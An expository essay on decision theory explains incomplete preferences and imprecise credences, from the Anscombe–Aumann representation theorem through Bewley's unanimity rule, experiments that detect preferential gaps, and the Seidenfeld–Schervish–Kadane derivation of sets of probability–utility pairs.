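# Incomplete preferences and imprecise credences: when an agent cannot be factored into one probability and one utility

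## What describing an agent by one probability and one utility requires

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equally good. It has imprecise credences when its beliefs are too unsettled for a single probability function and are better described by a set of them. The standard theory of rational choice excludes both kinds of agent because it describes every agent's beliefs by exactly one probability function and its values by exactly one utility function. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and Leonard Savage built that theory in works published between 1931 and 1954. Much of the research on incomplete preferences starts from the version that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963, because a theorist can drop one of its axioms and work out what follows from the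 rest.

### States, prizes and acts

A state is one way the world might turn out. Exactly one state is actual, and the agent does not know which. A prize is anything the agent may end up with, and an act is an option that yields a prize, or a lottery over prizes, depending on the state. Anscombe and Aumann worked with acts that assign to each state a lottery with known chances. They called these acts horse lotteries, and Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023) explain the metaphor in *About Subjective Probability*. A horse race, whose odds nobody can infer from past frequencies, decides which roulette wheel the agent spins.

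*A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) gives an example of an act whose payoff depends on which of two states occurs. If the Republicans win the next presidential election, the act pays $10 or $20 with equal chances. If they lose, it pays $5 with chance 0.25 and $10 with chance 0.75.

To evaluate an act, the standard theory multiplies the utility of the prize in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the results:

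expected utility of an act = Σₛ p(s) × u(prize in state s)

If the act yields a lottery in some state, the lottery's average utility replaces u(prize). Suppose an agent gives a Republican win probability 0.6. Utility has no natural zero or unit, so let the worst prize W (here $5) have utility 0 and the best prize B (here $20) have utility 1. Suppose $10 has utility 0.4 on this scale, and the act has utility 0.7 if the Republicans win and 0.3 if they lose. The act's expected utility is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, so the agent prefers it to a sure $10.

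The same information fits in a table whose entries are v(s,c) = p(s)u(c), the contribution that prize c makes when the agent receives it in state s:

| | $5 (W) | $10 | $20 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans win | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Republicans lose | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The value of a horse lottery is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by the chance of that prize in that state. Because B has utility 1, the last column is the probability function. The utility of $10 is its entry divided by the last entry in its row, which gives 0.4 in both rows.

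Not every table is the product of a probability function and a single utility function. If the middle column were 0.30 and 0.10, $10 would be worth half as much as $20 after a Republican win but only a quarter as much after a loss, so the table could not be factored this way. It would still give every act a value and so rank them all. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, calls any such table a state-dependent expected-utility function, and reserves the term "probability/utility pair" (a pair, for short) for tables that split into p(s) and u(c).

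### The axioms and what follows from them

Anscombe and Aumann started from an agent's preferences between acts and asked when a pair must lie behind them. In words, their conditions come to this:

1. Ordering. Preferences are transitive (an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z prefers X to Z) and complete (for any two acts, the agent prefers one or is indifferent).
2. Independence. An agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a given chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise. The reverse holds too.
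3. Continuity. If X is better than Y and Y better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. This excludes prizes of infinite value.
4. State-independence. An agent's ranking of two lotteries is the same whichever state it receives them in, leaving aside states to which it gives no probability.

There is also a housekeeping condition, that the agent is not indifferent between everything.

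The first three conditions already yield a number V for every act, with higher numbers for preferred acts, and with the V of a gamble between two acts equal to the weighted average of their Vs. It follows that V splits up state by state. For any act X, suppose a fair coin decides between "X if the Republicans win, $5 if they lose" and "$5 if they win, X if they lose". In each state the agent faces the same chances as if the coin had decided between X and a sure $5, so the two gambles are the same act and have the same V. Since a sure $5 has value 0, the V of X must equal the sum of the Vs of the two acts in the first gamble, which makes a table v(s,c) possible. State-independence then forces the rows of the table to be proportional to one another, which is exactly the condition for splitting the table into a probability and a utility.

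Bastianello and Vergopoulos state the theorem in its modern form, due to Peter Fishburn. Preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if some probability function and some non-constant utility function represent them. The probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Setting the utility of W to 0 and the utility of B to 1 therefore leaves exactly one pair of probability and utility functions.

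The construction also gives a way to measure beliefs. Suppose an agent compares a bet that pays $20 if the Republicans win and $5 otherwise with roulette lotteries over the same two prizes. The agent's probability of a Republican win is the chance of $20 at which it is indifferent between the bet and the lottery. If its preferences are complete, it can compare the bet with every such lottery and has a single switching point. Without completeness, there may be a range of chances over which it prefers neither.

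Nau points out that even when preferences are complete, no record of them can establish that a prize has the same value in every state. The agent in the table above might give each election result a probability of 0.5, but care 1.2 times as much about every prize after a Republican win and 0.8 times as much after a loss. Multiplying the probabilities by these weights gives the same 0.60 and 0.40, so the agent would make all the same choices. Reading the last column as the agent's beliefs therefore relies on the convention that a prize's value doesn't depend on the state, and the axioms provide no test of that convention.

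### Why completeness is the axiom in doubt

Completeness requires the agent to prefer one act or be indifferent for every pair of acts, and the acts include every possible assignment of lotteries to states, nearly all of which the agent will never meet. Economists often define rationality as completeness plus transitivity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were less sure about completeness, and allowed that it might be more realistic to admit cases where a person can say neither that they prefer one option nor that they like both equally.

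Aumann (1962) went further in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He thought completeness, like some other axioms of utility theory, was inaccurate as a description of real life, but it was the only one of these that he also found "hard to accept even from a normative viewpoint" (quoted in Karni and Vierø 2020, *Comparative Incompleteness*). He argued that some comparisons are too hypothetical or too complicated for an honest answer, and that in others the agent has only a rough preference. For example, someone may prefer cocoa to a lottery that is three parts coffee to one part tea, and have the opposite preference when the proportions are reversed, without being able to name the proportion at which their preference changes. Karni and Vierø add a more serious example, in which a patient must choose between a treatment that promises 20 more years at 70 percent quality of life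 and one that promises 15 years at 90 percent.

Savage's position on completeness was more mixed than later citations of him suggest. The first postulate in Savage (1972), *Foundations of Statistics*, is that acts have a complete and transitive ordering. In defending it, he argues only for transitivity, citing the discomfort he feels on discovering that he prefers f to g, g to h and h to f, and how readily he then gives up one of the three preferences. He reports no similar discomfort at having no preference, and he admits some temptation to treat certain acts as incomparable, since this would fit the feeling of indecision better than indifference does. He guesses that the idea would prove "a blind alley", taking away much of the theory's power for little gain in realism, but adds that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the matter. Seidenfeld and colleagues present their work as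 taking up the possibility he raised.

Defenders of completeness can reply that the patient will still take one treatment or the other, and that if preference is whatever choice reveals, the patient's preferences have no gap. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, rejects this definition of preference. On his account, a rational person does the best they can, by reason and the available information, to further their own interests and values, but not every choice has to serve a preference. Where a person's values do not settle a choice, they may choose haphazardly without being irrational. The usual objection is that haphazard choices can combine into a sure loss. Whether they do depends on how the agent chooses over time, which Bewley treats as a separate matter. For a single choice, his case seems to me no weaker than the case for completeness, which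 rests mostly on the convenience of having one number per act.

Completeness describes people poorly, though how poorly depends on what counts as a preference. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, require a preference to survive irrelevant changes in how the question is asked. They cite an experiment on two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people asked to choose between them, 48 percent took the full clean-up. Another 170 people named the dollar figure that would make the two programmes equally good, and only 12 percent of their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up. Random wavering would not produce such a lopsided difference. A defender of completeness can still say that each way of asking elicits its own complete ranking, but then there is little reason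 to treat either ranking as what the person values.

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti 2022) provides more direct evidence. Subjects compared small, simple money gambles and could say that they were unable to rank a pair. In the main sample, 39 percent of subjects said this at least once, but subjects gave this answer in only about 3 percent of all comparisons.

### Unsettled beliefs or unsettled values

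The simplest ways of dropping completeness give up either the single probability or the single utility and keep the other. Nielsen and Rigotti illustrate both with a person who cannot decide between insurance policies, either because they are unsure how likely they are to fall ill or because they are unsure how much risk they are willing to bear.

Bewley's model covers the first kind of doubt. He named it after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. The agent has one utility function u and a set P of probability functions, and it compares acts by the unanimity rule:

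the agent strictly prefers X to Y exactly when the expected utility of X is higher than that of Y for every p in P

The earlier agent, for whom $10 has utility 0.4, may have an imprecise probability for a Republican win, ranging from 0.3 to 0.6. A bet that pays $20 on a Republican win and $5 otherwise has expected utility equal to that probability. The sure $10 is better at 0.3 and the bet is better at 0.6, so the agent prefers neither. It isn't indifferent either, because raising the sure prize slightly, to a utility of 0.42, still doesn't make the agent prefer it. A lack of preference that persists after such a small improvement is called a preferential gap. Bewley assumed complete preferences over lotteries with known chances, so in his model gaps arise only where probabilities are in doubt.

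In Bewley's model, two agents will bet with each other on an event only if the lowest probability one gives it exceeds the highest the other gives it. In the standard theory, any disagreement about the probability is enough for them to find odds at which both want to bet. Bewley thought his model was closer to how people behave outside casinos.

An agent with a set of probabilities can still have complete preferences. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, contrasts the unanimity rule with a cautious rule that scores each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. The cautious rule ranks every pair of acts, but it can violate Savage's sure-thing principle, a relative of independence, by which the ranking of two acts should not depend on what they yield in states where they agree. The unanimity rule satisfies this principle but can leave some pairs of acts unranked.

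The second model instead has one probability function and a set U of utility functions, and the agent prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every function in U. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.6 to a Republican win, but the utility of $10 ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 across U. The bet has expected utility 0.6 under every function in U, while the sure $10 has more under some and less under others, so the agent again cannot compare them. This agent still could not compare them if a roulette wheel replaced the election, but Bewley's agent could.

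Aumann began this line of work in 1962 with *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. One of its theorems was false as stated, and Aumann (1964) corrected it by strengthening the assumptions. The full representation came later; *Optimal Consumption--Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences* (2023) credits Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok with the first representation by a set of expected utilities, in 2004.

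Which model fits people better is partly an empirical question. Nielsen and Rigotti based their gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb, and asked subjects how sure they were of its probability. Gaps in preferences were reported by 43 percent of those who were unsure and 36 percent of those who were certain. These self-reports are weak evidence, since nobody was paid for them. But when the experimenters replaced the word of the day with an event of stated probability, the share of subjects reporting gaps stayed the same. In this setting, unsettled values seem to explain most of the gaps. The same may not hold for elections or epidemics, where probabilities are much harder to estimate.

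The two models have the same mathematical structure. With u fixed, expected utility changes linearly as p moves from one probability function to another, so if X beats Y under two probability functions, it also beats Y under every weighted average of them. Adding all the weighted averages of P's members therefore changes no preference, and we can always assume that P is convex, meaning that it already contains them. The same holds for U when p is fixed. Convexity matters because the standard way of deriving such sets from preferences separates convex sets with a plane.

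*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella 2012) showed that, given independence and continuity, an agent fits at least one of these two models exactly when its preferences satisfy a partial form of completeness. An agent whose preferences don't satisfy it fits neither model, and its beliefs and values may both be unsettled. Suppose an agent is torn between two overall views. On the first, a Republican win has probability 0.9 and $10 has utility 0.6; on the second, the figures are 0.3 and 0.2. Both views favour the bet over the sure $10, by 0.9 to 0.6 and by 0.3 to 0.2, so by unanimity the agent prefers the bet. If we instead list the probabilities and utilities separately and allow every combination, that preference disappears, because probability 0.3 with utility 0.6 favours the sure $10. Averaging the two views' tables also fails, because it gives 0.30 and 0.10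 in the middle column, which is the altered table from earlier that no single probability and utility produce. When an agent's preferences leave both its beliefs and its values open, we therefore also need to know which probabilities go with which utilities, and whether its preferences alone can settle this.

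## Finding out whether an agent has a gap in its preferences

To describe an agent by a set of probability-utility pairs, an observer first has to establish that the agent has gaps in its preferences, and the obvious signs are ambiguous. An agent that hesitates, flips a coin or declines to choose may lack a preference between the options, but it may also find them exactly equal or have a ranking it has not yet worked out.

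### Telling a gap from a tie

The standard test, which follows from the definition of a preferential gap, is to improve one option slightly and check whether the agent now prefers it. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, imagines someone choosing between a career of travel and adventure and a secure job with a regular income. If this person prefers neither, and still prefers neither after a small raise in the secure job's salary, the two were not equal to begin with, because the raise would have broken a tie. In general, there is a gap when A+ is better than A, but the agent has no ranking between A and B or between A+ and B. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument and use it against the view that two comparable things must stand in one of three relations, "better than", "worse than" or "equally good", which Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls a trichotomy.

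The test assumes that anything better than A is also better than whatever ties with A. Broome counts this as a principle of logic, but a real agent can violate it by failing to notice small differences, so a test with a one-dollar raise gives only weak evidence of a gap. Varying the salary over a wide range is safer. At most one salary can tie with the adventurous career, because every higher salary would then be better and every lower one worse. If the person has no preference across a range of $20,000, no salary inside that range is a tie, and the range is too wide for inattention to explain the lack of preference. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) shows that the test is one of three arguments of the same kind, and derives the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. It also finds that a gap revealed this way need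 not be an obstacle to rational choice.

Seidenfeld and colleagues use a stricter definition of indifference. Call two acts unranked when the agent prefers neither, which leaves open whether they tie. X and Y are indifferent only if, for all acts Z and T and every chance x above 0:

"X with chance x, otherwise Z" is unranked against T exactly when "Y with chance x, otherwise Z" is unranked against T

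The small-improvement test is the special case where x is 1 and T is A+. The agent ranks A+ against A but not against B, so it is not indifferent between A and B.

Mixtures can also distinguish a gap from indifference. Bewley's agent, with a probability of 0.3 to 0.6 for a Republican win and a utility of 0.4 for $10, has no preference between a sure $10 and a bet that pays $20 if the Republicans win. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets one of these options or the opposite bet, which pays $20 if the Republicans lose. Mixing the two bets gives an even chance of $20 whoever wins, which is worth 0.5 at every probability in the set. Mixing the sure $10 with the opposite bet is worth between 0.4 and 0.55, depending on the probability. The agent therefore prefers the first mixture to a roulette lottery with a 45 percent chance of $20, but has no preference between that lottery and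 the second mixture. Since replacing the bet on a Republican win with the sure $10 changed a preference, the agent was not indifferent between them.

Under this definition, indifference is transitive, and an agent can swap acts it is indifferent between anywhere without changing its preferences. Neither property has to hold for acts the agent merely leaves unranked. But because the definition covers every possible mixture, no finite number of successful swaps can establish indifference, although a single failed one disproves it.

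A gap can also be too wide for any small improvement to close. In an example from Seidenfeld and colleagues, the agent knows only that a prize is better than W and worse than B, so the prize's utility could be any number strictly between 0 (for W) and 1 (for B). The agent has no preference between this prize and any lottery over W and B, even one that gives a 99 percent chance of B.

### Vagueness and ignorance

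Broome does not think that the small-improvement test reveals a definite absence of ranking. As the salary of the secure job falls, there seems to be no exact dollar at which the job stops being better than the adventurous career. Suppose there is a border zone of salaries where it is neither true nor false that the job is better. In that zone it is false that the adventurous career is better. By Broome's collapsing principle, if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. The job is therefore better throughout the border zone, which contradicts the assumption that this was neither true nor false. So either the gap has sharp edges, or it is vague all the way through and there is no salary at which it is true that neither career is better.

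To defend the principle, Broome imagines a prize for the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye is greater but not false that Exe is, the judges need not hesitate to give the prize to Exe. Critics have offered counterexamples to the principle, and the argument depends almost entirely on it. But the small-improvement test has a problem even without the principle. Espinoza (2008) argues in *The small improvement argument* that the test cannot distinguish a true absence of ranking from vagueness in the words "better", "worse" and "equally good".

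Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, go further and deny that such comparisons have any gaps. They hold that if two things can both be assessed for how good they are, one is at least as good as the other, and that the same is true for every other comparative, such as "taller" or "more beautiful". They argue that we need this principle to explain why several everyday patterns of inference seem valid. If they are right, when someone can't say which career is better, either the language is unclear or there is a fact they don't know.

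One reply is that if the problem were merely verbal, people could solve it by agreeing on how to use a word. If it is unclear whether a patch of colour is red, they can agree to call it red and lose nothing. But agreeing to call the secure job "better" would leave the person choosing a career as torn as before. What is better for an agent can also differ from what the agent prefers, since one career may be better for a person who has formed no preference for it.

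The vagueness reading makes little difference to how we model an agent. If there are several acceptable ways of making the agent's preferences precise, each a complete ranking with its own probability and utility, then the agent definitely prefers X to Y when all the rankings agree that it does. This is the unanimity rule. The ignorance reading is a more serious rival, because it supposes that the agent has a single complete ranking which it cannot see. The agent's forced choices should then follow that ranking, apart from mistakes, and experimenters can look for signs of this.

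### Locating the source of a gap

A gap between two sure prizes points to unsettled values, since no probabilities are involved. A gap between a bet and a roulette lottery points to unsettled beliefs if both pay only B or W, because the bet's expected utility is then the probability of winning it, whichever utility function the agent uses.

Karni and Vierø measure gaps in belief and gaps in taste separately. For belief gaps, the agent compares a bet with lotteries that have the same stakes and known chances, and the measure is the width of the range of chances at which it cannot rank them. For taste gaps, the agent compares a lottery of known chances with sure sums of money, and the measure is the width of the range of sums it cannot rank against the lottery. Comparing a bet directly with sure sums gives an overall measure that combines both kinds of gap.

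Suppose the agent's probability of winning the $20-or-$5 bet ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, so the average payout ranges from $9.50 to $14. A cautious agent would accept a smaller sure sum instead, and the difference from the average payout is its risk premium. Say the largest premium it might apply at probability 0.3 is $2, and the smallest it might apply at 0.6 is $1. It then has no preference between the bet and sure sums from $7.50 to $13. Of that $5.50 range, $4.50 comes from the spread in probabilities and $1 from the difference between the premiums. Because the two premiums belong to different lotteries, their difference can be negative and does not measure the taste gap alone. Karni and Vierø prove that this difference becomes negligible relative to the stakes as the stakes shrink, so small bets come close to measuring beliefs alone.

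Unsettled beliefs and unsettled values are each enough to produce many real gaps. If the agent's probability ranges from 0.3 to 0.6 and the utility of $10 ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, in any combination, it has no preference between the bet and a sure $10. Fixing only the probability, at 0.6, would leave the gap open, as would fixing only the utility, at 0.4. So if an experimenter tells the agent the probability and the gap persists, unsettled values are enough to produce it, but the agent's beliefs may also have been unsettled before the experimenter stated the probability.

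### Letting people say that they don't know

Nielsen and Rigotti ran their word-of-the-day experiment online with 639 people. One reference gamble paid $9 if the word was not a verb and $11 if it was. The other paid $14 and $2 in the same two cases. Subjects compared each reference with 25 gambles and could rank either one higher, rank them "exactly the same", or answer that they did not know. Their payment depended on an algorithm that learned from their answers and then picked a gamble for them from a pair they had not seen. The algorithm ignored every "don't know", so subjects had a reason to choose that answer when any other would have given the algorithm false information about their preferences.

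People seemed to distinguish gaps from ties. When the experimenters asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93 percent called it a tie and fewer than 1 percent said they did not know. They mostly reported ties with gambles close to the reference and gaps with gambles further away. In another treatment, the experimenters hid some payoffs or wrote them as awkward sums, and the share of subjects reporting at least one gap rose from 39 to 76 percent.

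Besides the similar rates of gaps among sure and unsure subjects, other evidence points to unsettled values rather than unsettled beliefs. Among the unsure, subjects who gave a wider range of probabilities did not report more gaps. One subject was certain that the probability was 40 percent and still could not rank 14 pairs. Nielsen and Rigotti also compared subjects who were told the probability was one third or one half with unsure subjects whose own estimates were similar. Near one third, subjects reported gaps in 3.1 percent of comparisons when the probability was stated and 2.9 percent when it was not. Near one half, the figures were 2.0 and 3.0 percent, so unsettled beliefs do seem to have contributed there. The evidence is also limited to small gambles on an event that few people care about, and subjects had a list of past words to guide their estimates.

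The same subjects also made every comparison without being allowed to call it a tie or say they didn't know. When they were forced to choose, 4.0 percent of choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7 percent of strict preferences when they could decline to rank (3.3 percent if violations involving ties are included). This is weak evidence against a hidden complete ranking. Of the forced choices that violated transitivity, 29 percent involved a pair that the subject had elsewhere marked as a tie or a gap, but so did 22 percent of the forced choices that respected it.

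Subjects also reversed 14 percent of the strict preferences they had stated. These reversals were most common on the questions where other subjects reported gaps, with correlations of about 0.8. If every reversal counts as a gap, 98 percent of subjects had one. However, random error on difficult questions could produce the same pattern, and the design cannot rule that out.

Estimates of how common gaps are depend on the method. In the earlier experiments that Nielsen and Rigotti survey, about 10 percent of subjects said "I do not know" when this meant the experimenter would choose for them. When subjects could pay a small cost to put off choosing a headset, 35 percent did so. When subjects could mark themselves as unsure but still had to name a switching point, 87 percent marked at least one answer.

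### Choosing to randomise

Another approach is to let people choose a lottery over the two options. In *Indecisiveness*, Qiu (2019) offered subjects €20 in a month or an immediate sum from €11 to €20, and let them set the odds of receiving each. The vast majority randomised for at least two of the immediate sums. Indifference cannot explain this, because a person who prefers more money now to less can be indifferent between the immediate sum and the delayed €20 for only one of those sums. But some people with complete preferences like to hedge, and would choose a mixture because they rank it above both options. Qiu's own model, in which a person combines several utility functions into one overall score, predicts this preference for mixing.

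Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tried to separate the two explanations by asking what people would pay to randomise. Someone who likes hedging should pay something to randomise, while someone who merely can't rank the options need not. About half of their subjects behaved as a version of Bewley's model predicts.

*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) identifies answers that a person who hedges but has complete preferences could not give. In the experiment, 218 Toronto students saw pairs of shapes and bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Because there was only one prize, any gap in their preferences had to come from their beliefs. In each of 12 rounds, they compared the bet on the left shape with lotteries whose chances of winning ranged from 0 to 100 percent, then did the same for the bet on the right shape.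 They could mark an interval of chances within which a fair coin would decide between the bet and the lottery. Finally, they chose between the two bets or set the odds for a mixture of them.

Suppose a subject marks 45 to 55 percent for both bets. At 55 percent, the subject chose a coin flip between the left bet and the lottery over the lottery itself, and did the same with the right bet. If their preferences are complete, each coin flip must be at least as good as the lottery. If they also like hedging or are neutral about it, an even mixture of the two coin flips must be at least as good as the lottery too. But exactly one of the bets wins, so this mixture gives a 52.5 percent chance of the prize, which is worse than the lottery's 55 percent. A subject with a gap in their preferences avoids the contradiction, because choosing the coin flip shows only that they did not prefer the lottery.

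The subjects' answers fitted a single probability in 53 percent of rounds. Subjects marked at least one interval in 41 percent of rounds, and in 43 percent of those rounds their answers contradicted every complete preference that allows for hedging. Subjects mixed the two bets in 63 percent of all rounds. Halevy and colleagues attribute 32 percent of this mixing to indifference and 30 percent to incomplete preferences, and count the remaining 38 percent as consistent with hedging.

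One pair of images shows the difference between a tie and a gap. Subjects were about equally good at picking the larger of two squares and the larger of two rectangles with nearly the same areas. Half of them gave both bets a chance of exactly 50 percent for the squares, but only 18 percent did for the rectangles. They marked intervals in 32 percent of rounds with the squares and 54 percent with the rectangles, where they had to weigh two side lengths against each other.

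The 30 percent figure may be too low, because people with gaps can also give answers that fit complete preferences. But it was reached by elimination, so it also includes any subject who was confused or who violated the weak form of transitivity that the test assumes. The test also assumes that subjects treat each question separately. Confusion does not seem to explain most of the result, because 63 percent of those who did well on a comprehension quiz contradicted the complete models at least once, compared with 73 percent of all subjects. Halevy and colleagues also criticise Nielsen and Rigotti's payment scheme, under which honest answers are not always optimal and subjects cannot indicate to the algorithm that they want to randomise.

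### Evidence from markets and elections

Outside the laboratory, observers usually see only what people chose. Karni and Vierø point to inertia as one sign of a gap. Suppose an agent holds equal amounts of two securities, one paying a dollar if the Republicans win and the other a dollar if they lose. If its probability of a Republican win ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, and it trades only when it prefers the result to its current holdings, it will keep them as long as the first security costs between 0.43 and 1.5 times as much as the second. A cautious agent that maximizes its lowest expected utility does the same at equal holdings. An observer can tell the two agents apart when holdings are unequal, because then only the agent with gaps stays put over a range of prices.

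Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, use only totals, such as vote counts. They assign each person an upper and a lower utility for each option, and derive bounds on how these utilities are distributed in the population. With a suitable instrumental variable (roughly, something that affects choices but is unrelated to the preferences themselves), the data can refute the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. They apply the method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. Such a refutation would show that some voters have gaps in their preferences, but not which voters, or whether their beliefs or values are responsible. Individual choices are also hard to use when the observer cannot pick the menus. Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, reports work with Daniel Cajueiro showing that, in this case, it is computationally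 hard to test whether choices fit any preference if completeness is not assumed.

### Paying an agent to report its range

Karni and Vierø also propose schemes that would reward an agent for reporting its range of probabilities honestly. The agent names a lower and an upper chance for a bet, and the experimenter then draws a chance r at random. If r is at or below the lower number, the agent gets the bet. If r is at or above the upper number, it gets a lottery that wins with chance r. If r is in between, the agent chooses between the bet and the lottery, but every payoff is reduced by a small fee. An agent that names too wide a range pays the fee even where it already has a preference, and one that names too narrow a range gives up a choice it would have liked to make later. If the fee is small enough, the agent does best by reporting its true range. Similar schemes that use guaranteed sums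 of money in place of r measure taste gaps and overall gaps.

Karni and Vierø present no data from human subjects, and their proof depends on how the agent chooses when it has no preference. They assume that, before the agent chooses, an impulse or a piece of information arrives at random and determines its choice. An agent that always chose a fixed default in these cases would gain nothing from choosing later, so it would have no reason to pay to delay the choice.

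Even accurate ranges can mislead an observer who pairs any value in one range with any value in another. If asked to compare each option with roulette lotteries, the earlier agent torn between two overall views would value the bet at a 0.3 to 0.9 chance of $20, and a sure $10 at a 0.2 to 0.6 chance of $20. These ranges overlap, which suggests a gap, yet the agent prefers the bet. To detect such a preference, the observer also has to ask the agent to compare bets directly with sure prizes.

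## Deriving the set of probability–utility pairs from recorded preferences

Seidenfeld and colleagues start with an agent's recorded preferences among acts and derive every probability–utility pair that fits them. Statisticians who study robustness usually start instead with a set of probability functions and a single loss function, and ask which conclusions hold for every probability function in the set. Earlier theorems, such as Peter Fishburn's from 1982, established only that some probability and utility agree with the preferences, and did not identify all the others that agree equally well.

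### Three axioms for an agent with gaps

The axioms apply to horse lotteries over a finite number of states and a finite or countably infinite list of prizes. X ≺ Y means the agent strictly prefers Y to X.

1. Strict partial order. The agent never prefers an act to itself, and if X ≺ Y and Y ≺ Z, then X ≺ Z.
2. Independence. For any acts X, Y and Z and any chance x above 0, X ≺ Y exactly when "X with chance x, otherwise Z" ≺ "Y with chance x, otherwise Z".
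3. Continuity under limits. Suppose acts X₁, X₂, … converge to X, acts Y₁, Y₂, … converge to Y, and Xₙ ≺ Yₙ for every n. Then Y ≺ Z implies X ≺ Z, and Z ≺ X implies Z ≺ Y.

A sequence of acts converges when the chance of each prize in each state converges. Axiom 1 drops completeness, and axiom 2 is the same independence condition that Anscombe and Aumann used. Axiom 3 concerns two sequences of acts, one converging to X and the other to Y, where the agent strictly prefers each act in the second sequence to the corresponding act in the first. The strict preference can disappear in the limit, so the agent need not prefer Y to X. But it should not prefer X to Y either, so if it prefers an act to Y, it must also prefer that act to X, and if it ranks an act below X, it must also rank that act below Y.

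Axiom 3 excludes infinitely small degrees of preference. Consider an agent that cares about money first and uses the colour of the banknote only to break ties. It prefers a blue $10 to a green $10. But however large n is, it would rather have a lottery that pays $20 with probability 1/n, and a green $10 otherwise, than a blue $10. As n grows, these lotteries converge to a green $10, which the agent likes less than the blue one. Axiom 3 then implies that the agent prefers the blue $10 to itself, which axiom 1 forbids.

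Anscombe and Aumann's continuity condition, the Archimedean axiom, is the usual way to exclude such preferences. Seidenfeld and colleagues reject it because it fails for the earlier agent, which knows only that a prize r is better than W and worse than B. The axiom requires the agent to prefer some gamble between W and B to r, and to prefer r to some other such gamble. Since r might be almost as bad as W or almost as good as B, the agent cannot rank it against any of these gambles.

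Yet each of this agent's utility functions is an ordinary one, with no infinitesimals, and together they form a convex set, so a theory of such sets ought to cover the agent. Axiom 3 does allow it. Axiom 3 and the Archimedean axiom differ in this way only when preferences are incomplete, since for complete preferences axioms 2 and 3 imply the Archimedean axiom. In *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, Zaffalon and Miranda (2015) similarly argue that the Archimedean condition does not capture every problem that sets of expected utilities can model, and they propose a replacement that does.

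### Fixing one value at a time

The proof extends the agent's incomplete preferences one act at a time until they are complete, then collects all the complete orderings this process could produce.

It starts by setting up a scale. If the original acts have no best and worst members, Theorem 2 in the 1995 paper allows a theorist to add two new prizes, B and W, such that every original act lies strictly between them and no preference among the original acts changes. Setting the utility of W to 0 and the utility of B to 1 keeps every value between 0 and 1. If the utility of r in the example above were set to 1 instead, the utility of B would be 1/x, where x is the utility of r on the W-to-B scale, and would grow without limit as x approaches 0. At this stage B and W are only the best and worst acts overall. The theorem doesn't ensure that W is the worst prize to receive in each state taken separately.

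The next step is to find which values an act could have:

lower bound of X = the highest chance x at which the agent prefers X to "B with chance x, otherwise W"

upper bound of X = the lowest chance x at which the agent prefers "B with chance x, otherwise W" to X

The exact definitions take limits along acts that converge to X, so a bound may be a chance that the agent's preferences approach without reaching. If there is no such chance, the bounds are 0 and 1. The lower bound never exceeds the upper one, and the two are equal exactly when the agent is indifferent between X and the lottery at that chance.

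Now choose an act H with a gap between its bounds, pick any value v strictly inside the gap, and declare the agent indifferent between H and the lottery L that gives B with chance v and W otherwise. This decision has consequences for other acts. Let G be a mixture of H and L, and let G′ be the same mixture with the weights swapped. If H and L are equally good, so are G and G′. The new preferences therefore follow this rule:

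In the new preferences, X ≺ Y exactly when the old preferences had "X with chance x, otherwise G" ≺ "Y with chance x, otherwise G′" for some G and G′ and some chance x above 0.

For the agent whose probability for a Republican win ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, a bet that pays $20 if the Republicans lose could have any value from 0.4 to 0.7. Fixing the value of the bet on the Republicans at 0.5 also fixes the value of the bet against them at 0.5. An even mixture of the two bets gives a 50 percent chance of $20 whoever wins. Replacing the bet on the Republicans with L, which now has the same value, and the bet against them with a 51 percent chance of $20 raises this to 50.5 percent. The agent already preferred 50.5 percent to 50, so it now prefers the 51 percent lottery to the bet against the Republicans. The same reasoning puts that bet below every lottery with more than a 50 percent chance of $20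 and above every lottery with less.

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that the new preferences include all the old ones, satisfy the three axioms and preserve every earlier indifference. The theorist can then recompute the bounds, which never widen, and move on to another act. The list of acts only needs to include those that pay some prize in one state and a fixed prize in every other state, because the value of any act with finitely many possible prizes follows from the values of finitely many of these. At the end of the list every act has a value V, and ranking acts by V gives a complete ordering (Theorem 3).

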